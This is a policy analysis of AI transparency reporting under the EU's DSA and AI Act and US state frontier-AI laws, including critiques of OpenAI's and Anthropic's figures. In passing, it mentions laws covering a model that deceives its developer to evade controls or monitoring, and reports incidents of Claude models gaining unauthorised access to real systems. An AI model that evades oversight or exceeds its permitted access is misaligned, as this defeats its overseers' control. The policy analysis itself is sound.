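| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the model | 600 | 980 | 600 |
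| Blocked by the filter | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 100 | 5 | 385 |

The number of blocked answers falls from 300 to 15 in both versions of July, although the company has almost eliminated harmful answers in one and nearly quadrupled them in the other. Counts of a social network's removals have a similar flaw, but it is worse for a chatbot because the company controls both the model that produces the content and the filter that blocks it. Training the model to refuse is probably the company's most important safety measure, and a count of moderation actions would make successful training look like a drop in enforcement.

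Platform disclosure rules would fit a chatbot if they counted the answers that reach users. A chatbot's answers are the company's own output, which is a good objection to the existing definition but hardly a reason to require less disclosure. The company can't say, as a social network can, that it did not write the harmful content. A disclosure rule also doesn't have to settle who is legally liable for an answer, since a company can count false or dangerous answers whoever is liable.

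Some of the DSA's figures carry over to chatbots much better than others.

| Figure for a platform | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Monthly users of the chatbot or its search function | Well, if the rule specifies which |
| Orders to remove content | Orders to stop giving certain answers | Poorly, because the model can give the same answer in new words |
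| Notices from users | Reports of bad answers | Partly, because usually only one person sees each answer |
| Removals and suspensions | Blocked answers, warnings and bans | Poorly, for the reason in the example above |
| Accuracy of automated tools | Accuracy of the chatbot's classifiers | Well, if the rule specifies the test material |
| Share of views that broke the rules | Share of answers that break a defined rule | Well, but someone must define the harm and check a sample |

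The figure in the last row is the most useful, but it is among the least standardised on social networks. Copying the DSA's templates would therefore give AI companies very little guidance on the figure that suits them best, while giving detailed instructions for others that fit them badly.

The public database of decisions would be especially hard to copy for a chatbot. A platform can remove a post once and list it once, but a chatbot produces a new text each time, so a database of blocked answers would contain huge numbers of slightly different entries, many of them based on private conversations. Having an auditor inspect a random sample seems more practical.

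### A report designed for AI models

In their 2024 proposal for Foundation Model Transparency Reports, Bommasani and colleagues kept the idea of a regular report but replaced most of its contents. Foundation models are large AI models, including language models, that companies can adapt to many tasks.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" draws six principles from the record of social media transparency reports. A company should publish everything in one place, organise it around specific questions, and give readers enough context to interpret it. Someone other than the company should decide what the report includes. Every company should use the same format and fully describe how it calculated each statistic. The proposed report uses the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which some of the same researchers helped create. The paper also compares the indicators with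 six government policies, because a single report that satisfied several laws would cost companies less.

The argument for starting early is persuasive. Social networks began reporting on their moderation only after outsiders had documented serious harm, and by then each company had its own way of counting. AI companies could adopt a common method before their practices become as fixed.

The DSA's common format later helped, but the accuracy figures were still nearly impossible to compare because each company chose its own method. The requirement for a fully specified method therefore looks like the most important of the six principles.

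The indicators are a weaker part of the proposal, which would have companies report on a regular schedule, as platforms do. As in the 2025 edition of the index, few of the indicators are operating metrics, and a company needs to update many of them only when it releases a new model.

*Searching for Answers*, which supports the designation of ChatGPT, cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform's compliance with the law as a whole. Reports are presumably a small part of that cost. High costs could still discourage new competitors, although they would not face them until they reached the threshold of 45 million users.

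### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Chatbot makers had to report under the DSA's general rules before any of them reached the strictest tier. OpenAI's first report covers February 17 to December 31, 2024. It lists the actions OpenAI could take, such as closing an account, disabling the link to a shared conversation, blocking a search result or removing a custom GPT from the public directory. All of these deal with users or with material from users and websites. According to the report, OpenAI checked content against its own policies first and considered the law only if somebody alleged that the content was illegal. It therefore classified all moderation it did on its own initiative as enforcement of its terms, so readers could not learn how much illegal content it had found.

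The DSA's disclosure rules also cover the "possible rate of error" of automated tools. In response, OpenAI reported a 42% improvement in a classifier's "area under precision recall curve" on an internal test. A classifier usually gives each text a score, and the company flags texts that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more violations but usually causes more false alarms. The curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it summarises the result in one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

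The 42% improvement in that number does not give an error rate. If it is relative to the old score, the area could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.65 to 0.92, and those scores would describe very different classifiers. Even the exact area would not show how many harmless texts OpenAI wrongly flagged, which depends on the threshold it used. The figure is still informative about performance across languages. OpenAI reported improvements in 98% of the languages it tested, and the new version performed better in Polish, for example, than the old one had in English.

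OpenAI's transparency report for 2025 uses the European Commission's templates. The accompanying *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the choices behind the figures. Several of these figures could mislead a reader who saw only the spreadsheets.

OpenAI sometimes warns users before taking further action, and it reported these warnings as suspensions of the service. A company that counted this way would report 1,000 suspensions if it sent 900 warnings and suspended 100 accounts. This makes OpenAI's enforcement look harsher than it was, although OpenAI disclosed the choice, and a form designed around removing posts and closing accounts may not have offered a better option. OpenAI can also count several actions against a single piece of content.

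The times are harder to interpret. For each broad category of notice, OpenAI reported the median of the subcategories' median times, without weighting them by number of notices. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 notices with a median of 1 hour, and two others have 10 notices each, with medians of 100 and 200 hours. The published figure would be 100 hours, although OpenAI had dealt with about half of all the notices within an hour.

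OpenAI also recorded each notice under the category its sender chose, but recorded any action under the category its reviewers considered correct. Dividing actions by notices in a category such as hate speech could therefore give a meaningless figure for how often OpenAI agrees with those complaints.

OpenAI reported no orders from EU member states in 2025, but the "0" in the template means only that no order met the DSA's definition. According to a separate report that is not limited to DSA orders, the company received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of that year.

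Anthropic's overview, published in February 2026, covers May to December 2025. The company considers only some features of its chatbot, Claude.ai, to be covered by the DSA, and describes the Commission's templates as "not always suitable" for such a service. The actions it reports include measures against accounts and blocking web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material. Its search provider does some of this blocking for it.

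Anthropic also describes how it trains Claude to avoid harmful answers. It considers this training outside the law's scope but mentions it because it makes users less likely to see harmful content. The overview explains this most important protection in words, while the figures in the templates cover web links and accounts. Anthropic's complaint about the templates serves its own interests, since companies generally prefer to report less, but the structure of the form supports the complaint.

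### Search engines that already write answers

Google Search and Bing have been in the strictest tier since 2023 and now generate text themselves, so their reports suggest what disclosures ChatGPT's designation might produce.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. Google describes Search as hard to report on because it combines many sources and formats. It therefore counts its actions in five units: domains, hostnames, individual web addresses, images and "incidents" received through reporting channels. The first four apply to existing web pages and images. Only an incident could naturally include a false statement in an AI summary, and a count of incidents would not measure how many summaries were wrong or how many people saw them.

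Government orders are no more informative. Google received 36 removal orders under the DSA in that period, all about YouTube rather than Search. Bing received 31 orders from member states in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*. Even if all 31 had concerned AI-written answers, they would be too few to show how often Bing's answers are wrong.

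The Commission has used other powers to find out about generated content. Bing had been publishing reports since October 2023, but in March 2024 the Commission still had to ask Microsoft about the risks of its chatbot and image generator. It was not satisfied with the reply. It then issued a legally binding demand for internal documents and data, due by May 27, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels step up pressure on Bing over generative AI risks*. Its concerns included false answers (hallucinations) and the viral spread of deepfakes.

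Microsoft also mentions Bing's generative features in a report it files under the EU's code on disinformation. That report refers to the company's risk assessments under the DSA, which can cover a model's own words because they start from possible harms instead of moderation decisions. But the assessments do not have to include a rate that readers can follow from year to year. OpenAI will have to write a risk assessment too, and its first half-yearly report as a very large search engine is due within two months of the new duties taking effect, so by about March 2027.

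## What laws on frontier AI require, and whether they ask for running figures

ChatGPT came under the DSA's strictest duties because of how many people use its search function. California, New York, Illinois and the EU each have a newer law that covers companies because of the models they train. These laws require safety policies and reports of serious incidents, but none requires frontier developers to publish regular figures on how their models behave in use. A separate California law, SB 243, does require a yearly count from operators of companion chatbots.

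### Three similar state laws

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original text with wording close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the first state law to require a yearly outside audit of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

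The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
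|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
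| State's first yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue. Lawmakers cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

The laws still have effects outside the three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else.

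### What companies must write down

The main document is a "frontier AI framework", which each large developer must publish and follow. In it, the developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it applies, how it secures the model against theft and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

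Companies must also publish what the laws call a "transparency report" whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It lists the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, which Illinois requires in a machine-readable format. These reports have little in common with the half-yearly transparency reports of social networks. None of the three laws requires figures on what happens after release.

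Companies must produce some documents on a regular schedule. In Illinois, large developers must publish a summary of each yearly audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers whether the company complied with the law, so it need not contain figures on how the models behave. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts, and renew it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

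California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which requires the state's agreement in New York and Illinois but only notice to the state in California. These summaries are the documents most likely to contain useful figures, but they are confidential. They could include numbers that a regulator could follow over time, or they could contain no numbers at all.

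The frameworks and risk assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", which the laws define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The chatbot in the earlier example gave dangerous dosing advice to 100,000 people in a week. Even if hundreds of them died, the harm would fall outside the definition, because the deaths would come from many separate conversations and bad medical advice is not on the list.

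For the listed risks, a rate of harm would often be useless. A developer whose model has never helped anyone build a weapon would report zero every quarter, and the zero could reflect good protections or luck. A description of the protections and how the company tested them is more informative. Running figures could still help if they measured warning signs, such as how often test requests for help with a biological weapon get past the live product's filters.

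A company could legally bind itself to publish such a figure by promising to do so in its framework, because breaking its own framework is a violation. If it promised to publish its filter's miss rate every quarter and didn't, it could be penalized. It could later remove the promise by amending the framework and explaining why. The threat of a penalty also gives companies a good reason to keep their frameworks vague.

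### Which incidents they must report

A "critical safety incident" is any of four events. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

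This leaves out many events that a regulator would probably want to know about. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If an incident like these injures nobody and causes limited damage, the company must report it only if the model's behaviour meets the fourth definition.

The reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait until they are certain. All three states give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws.

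### The nearest the states come to a running figure

Each state must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report could include a count that readers can compare from year to year, but the agency would produce it rather than the companies. The numbers will probably be too small to show a trend. Suppose California reviews two incidents one year and four the next. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven.

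New York could go further without a new law. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act allows the responsible office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are all documents, such as information about what happened after an incident, but the list is explicitly open-ended. Any new requirement must fit the purpose of the Act, so requiring a figure on failed protections against biological weapons would be much easier to justify than requiring one on bad medical advice.

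California has no equivalent. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General power to write rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that lawmakers replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Those recommendations concern who the law should cover. California would have to pass another law to require a running figure.

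### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate other models as well. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale effects on public health and fundamental rights.

Article 55 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the companies behind these models to test them, reduce systemic risks and protect them against cyberattacks. Companies must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. A single death can count as a serious incident, so the EU rules cover individual deaths that the American laws leave out.

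The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies. The code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In November 2025 the Commission published a standard template for incident reports, according to MLex (2025).

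The EU came close to including regular figures in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Article 56 of the AI Act told officials to aim for codes that contained key performance indicators "as appropriate". But the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none and said none were expected in the final version. The drafters tightened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators might have measured only how well companies kept their commitments, not how often their models harmed anyone, but dropping them left the code without an obvious place for a standard running figure.

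The Commission can still request a running figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, including by requesting information. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for companies that do not properly supply what the Commission requests. For the company with revenue of $10 billion, that would be up to $300 million. An official could therefore demand six months of error rates for a particular filter. However, the public might never see the answer, and there would be no second figure to compare it with unless the Commission asked again.

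### Why lawmakers started with documents

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 largely adopted.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

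SB 53 seems a reasonable start, but it does much more to establish trust than to verify companies' claims. Suppose a company's framework promises that its filters will stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. California officials can read the promise, and they will hear about a failure that causes a catastrophe. But SB 53 does not require the company to give them regular data on whether the filters work, or to undergo an audit like the one in Illinois. Officials could check the promise against a quarterly miss rate from tests of the live filters.

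Singer, Bateman and colleagues also think California should strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They know the law's implementation well, but some of them now have a stake in it. One has joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

Anthropic had proposed a similar law in July 2025. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require companies to publish a safety framework, release a "system card" summarising the tests of each new model, and certify that they had followed the framework. Like SB 53, it would not require companies to disclose running figures. SB 53 is stricter in two ways, because the proposal has no duty to report incidents and would give companies 30 days to correct a violation.

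Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a much weaker one against requiring figures such as the number of users or the median time to fix a fault, which mean the same thing whatever the model can do. It applies partly to a rate of harmful answers, since the definition of harm can stay the same while the classifier that detects it changes.

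### Bills under discussion

Legislators proposed several more laws in 2026. All but one of those below would mainly add requirements for documents, inspections or incident reports, or would leave open whether developers must disclose running figures.

| Proposal | Where it stands | Would it require a regular number? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US House) | Introduced June 25, 2026 | No, only incident reports |
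| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Introduced July 23, 2026, and sent to two committees | Not among its main provisions |
| Disclosure bill (US Senate) | Announced September 24, 2026 | Possibly, depending on what it counts as disclosure |
| AB 1 (California) | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Not among its main provisions |
| SB 27 (California) | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Almost certainly, on the use of computing power |

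The June bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover and would have 48 hours to report the most serious cases to congressional leaders. Because the bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as harm, it would probably lead to more reports than the state laws.

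The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety practices continuously. These organisations might well collect running figures, which could then be checked but would not necessarily be public.

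The Senate bill also has sponsors from both parties. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that it would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The bill's value for measuring harm depends on its detailed wording, because a disclosure could be a safety policy or a monthly rate of harmful answers. All three federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

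California's new bills are at the start of a two-year session. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations and placing outside evaluators inside companies. A lower threshold would help because companies can train capable models with fewer operations over time.

SB 27 goes much further. It includes a monthly report and would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Officials can't enforce that limit unless someone measures the share regularly, so the bill more or less depends on a running figure. But that figure would describe work inside the company, not how chatbots treat their users.

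### Federal efforts to override the states

Congress could replace all these state laws with a national standard. According to Restrepo, disagreement over whether to do so has stalled federal AI policy for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including those that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

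The state laws leave room for a federal system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let companies meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. The danger is that Congress might override state disclosure laws without requiring any running figures itself. States could then no longer try different requirements to learn which are useful.

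### Can a state compel a number?

The First Amendment also limits what American governments can force companies to say. The most relevant ruling is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social networks to report to the Attorney General twice a year. They had to state whether their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and explain how they handled each. The court held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on politically charged subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

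A requirement to report a count may be easier to defend in court than a requirement to provide a description, because a company that reports 185 million users isn't taking a position on anything. Since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has treated duties to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial settings more leniently than other compelled speech. Such a duty generally must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome.

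AB 587 shows the limits of that argument. The law also required companies to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category, and the court blocked that requirement along with the descriptions. To count hate speech, a company first has to decide what hate speech is. The Ninth Circuit also found that the reports were not commercial speech, so the lenient standard did not apply. A count of monthly users requires no such judgment, but it is not an advertisement either, so California could not assume that the lenient standard would apply to it.

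Other cases partly support the argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment, because it required companies to give opinions. SB 53's risk assessments could face a similar objection, though the danger of biological weapons is much less politically divisive than hate speech. In November 2025 the same court suspended a California law that required companies to describe their financial risks from climate change, but refused to suspend one that required them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The difference fits the idea that numbers are legally safer to require, but the court gave no reasons, and the deadline for the descriptions was much closer.

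Courts elsewhere may be more lenient. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld a Texas law that required social networks to regularly publish counts of their moderation actions. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 without deciding whether the reporting duty was constitutional.

There is less case law on AI companies. In December 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, figures on a chatbot's answers would look more like facts about a product than like a social network's editorial choices.

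A disclosure law is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covers events that a company can count without making a political judgement. For example, a requirement to count "answers that recommended more than the maximum dose on the product label" is easier to defend than a requirement to count "harmful health misinformation", and it produces a better statistic. This approach would not work for political bias, because any definition is likely to be controversial.

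How a figure reaches the public can also affect whether a disclosure law holds up in court. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of past donations had gone to charity, even though that was a plain number. But the Court said the state could generally publish the financial forms it required fundraisers to file. By that reasoning, a law that required AI companies to file their figures with an agency for publication would be easier to defend than one that made every chatbot display its error rate.

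## Counts of users, uses and enforcement actions

A count is the simplest operating metric. It is the total number of times something happened in a set period, with no denominator, such as the number of messages a chatbot received in June. Counts of use include how many people use a product, how many messages they send, what they write about and how often they follow a link to another website. Counts of company action cover the company's response, such as warnings, bans, decisions on appeals and reports to authorities.

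A company's count of use can be close to complete because its software handles every message, but its count of enforcement actions reflects only the conduct it noticed.

### People, messages, topics and links

Developers may not know how many people use their models. If an airline builds its customer service chatbot on Claude, a million passengers may use the model while Anthropic sees one business customer. Wan and colleagues note that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information from those customers about how much people use their models and for what. Regulators could instead require such companies to disclose how many requests they process and which sales channels they lack usage data for.

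Conversations are also an awkward unit for measuring use, because one user might ask ten questions in a single conversation while another starts a new conversation for each. If a company redesigned its app to encourage long conversations, the number of conversations could fall while people used the chatbot more. Counting messages avoids this problem.

To count conversations by topic, a company needs a classifier and a fixed list of categories. Someone who asks whether to take a sleeping pill the night before a job interview is asking about both health and work. If the company allows only one topic per conversation, it has to choose between them, and if it allows several, the shares will add up to more than 100%. Either method is fine, but if a company switches from one to the other, its users' interests will seem to have changed.

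Links matter most to publishers, which lose visitors if people read a chatbot's summary instead of the original article. Suppose that in one month a chatbot uses a newspaper's articles in 10 million answers, shows 4 million links to them and sends the newspaper 100,000 visitors. The newspaper's own records show most of these visits, but only the chatbot company knows the other two numbers. Readers clicked 2.5% of the links, but only one answer in 100 led to a visit. The DSA does not require search engines to report any of these figures. A public total for all websites would show whether chatbots are sending fewer people to the web, and a private report to each publisher could give the figures for its own articles.

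Outsiders can estimate some counts of use with surveys. Emarketer, a market research firm, forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. These figures understate Claude's use because most of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses, which a survey of individuals largely misses.

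### How much companies disclose about use

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies are much more willing to publish their rules than to publish how people use their models. On average, the 13 companies met 69% of the indicators on usage policies, but only 25% of those on usage data and 29% of those on who uses a model and in which products. Six companies, including Google and Meta, met none of the five indicators on usage data. OpenAI met one and Anthropic met three. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

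The missing usage totals make other disclosures less useful. Some companies have published the environmental impact of an average chatbot exchange, but Wan and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the overall impact without knowing how much people use the chatbots. If an exchange uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, for example, a billion exchanges a day use 300 megawatt-hours and five billion use 1,500.

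The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Openness probably did decline, since some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The size of the decline is uncertain because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and the researchers had made some of the others stricter.

Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader on usage data because it published findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with Claude. Such studies can show a lot about what people use chatbots for, but they become operating metrics only if the company repeats them with the same categories and sampling method. A study of consumer conversations also leaves out business customers, who may use the model quite differently.

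### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic has voluntarily published enforcement counts since February 2025, when it launched its Transparency Hub website (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI's equivalent page has no count of banned accounts or appeals. The table combines figures from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The last column shows overturned bans divided by appeals.

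| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. These changes have at least five possible explanations, and readers cannot tell from the published figures which of them apply.

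The number of users may have grown. Anthropic publishes the number of bans but not the number of active accounts, so readers can't calculate the share of accounts it banned. If it had 20 million active accounts in late 2025 and 160 million in early 2026, it banned about 7% of them in both periods. If it still had 20 million in late 2025 but only 40 million in early 2026, the share quadrupled to about 29%.

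Revenue gives a rough idea of growth. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Bans rose 16.5-fold over the same year, so bans per million dollars of revenue rose only from about 595 to about 700. This suggests growth could explain most of the increase in bans. But revenue is a poor substitute for a count of accounts, because free accounts bring in nothing and one large business can pay millions.

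Misuse may also have become more common. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. This estimate is more informative than the count of bans in one respect, because it has a denominator. But there is no comparable figure for 2025, and the estimate seems to include everything those customers paid before Anthropic restricted them, not just what they paid for prohibited uses. Some banned customers also return with new accounts, so one person could account for many bans.

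Anthropic may also have gotten better at detecting misuse. It expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026, according to the S-1. That was too late to affect the 11.4 million bans, but it could raise the next count. The company could measure the effect by running the old and new systems on the same sample of accounts.

The rules may have widened as well. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also included violations of its terms of service and its policy on the countries where it offers Claude. A student in an unsupported country who uses Claude to edit an essay might therefore count the same as someone who uses it to write malware. The new wording already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million, so the change in wording alone cannot explain the later jump, though Anthropic may have begun to enforce the added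 rules more strictly. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company added a rule against repeatedly abusing Claude. Publishing the number of bans for each type of violation would let readers see the effect of such changes.

Finally, Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. Roughly 90% of appeals failed. One would expect a high failure rate if most of the bans were correct, although a careless appeals process would produce it too. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, concluded from the failure rate that the company would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender, but the figures do not support this. The rise in successful appeals is better evidence of a problem, but it could also mean that Anthropic now reviews appeals more generously.

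The counts give only a rough range for the number of mistaken bans. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of the total. If bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, the number was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because spammers with many accounts have little reason to appeal. It could still exceed 42,000, because some innocent people give up and some reviewers wrongly reject appeals.

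Timing adds more uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 overturned bans all came from the 398,000 appeals, or how many appeals were still waiting for a decision at the end of June. If they all did and 100,000 appeals were waiting, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14%.

A small audit would estimate the number of mistaken bans much better than any of these calculations. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 20 wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, or 150,000 to 350,000 wrongly banned accounts. This assumes the reviewers judge correctly, so it would help if they did not work for the team that issued the bans.

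### Reports to the authorities

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish how many reports of suspected child sexual abuse they make to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes such reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 15,079.

OpenAI's total is more than eight times as large, but Emarketer forecasts that ChatGPT has nearly seven times as many US users as Claude, and this difference could account for most of the gap. The totals do not show that ChatGPT is more dangerous or that OpenAI is more vigilant. The comparison with user numbers is very rough because the forecast covers only one country and does not measure how many images people upload.

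Anthropic's breakdown shows how the detection method affects the total. The company made 12,614 of its reports after hash matching, in which software turns each uploaded image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued. A further 193 concerned other matters, such as grooming. These figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

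The figures are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. The edition with the 5,005 figure was also the first to mention classifiers alongside hash matching. In 2026 Anthropic switched to counting reports, each of which can contain several pieces of content. New detection methods can't explain the whole increase, since hash matching alone led to 12,614 reports in early 2026, about 20 times the total from a year earlier. More users, more uploaded images and wider scanning could each explain part of the rest.

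OpenAI publishes both counts, which are nearly equal, at 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content. Requiring both from every company would add very little work and make such changes much less confusing.

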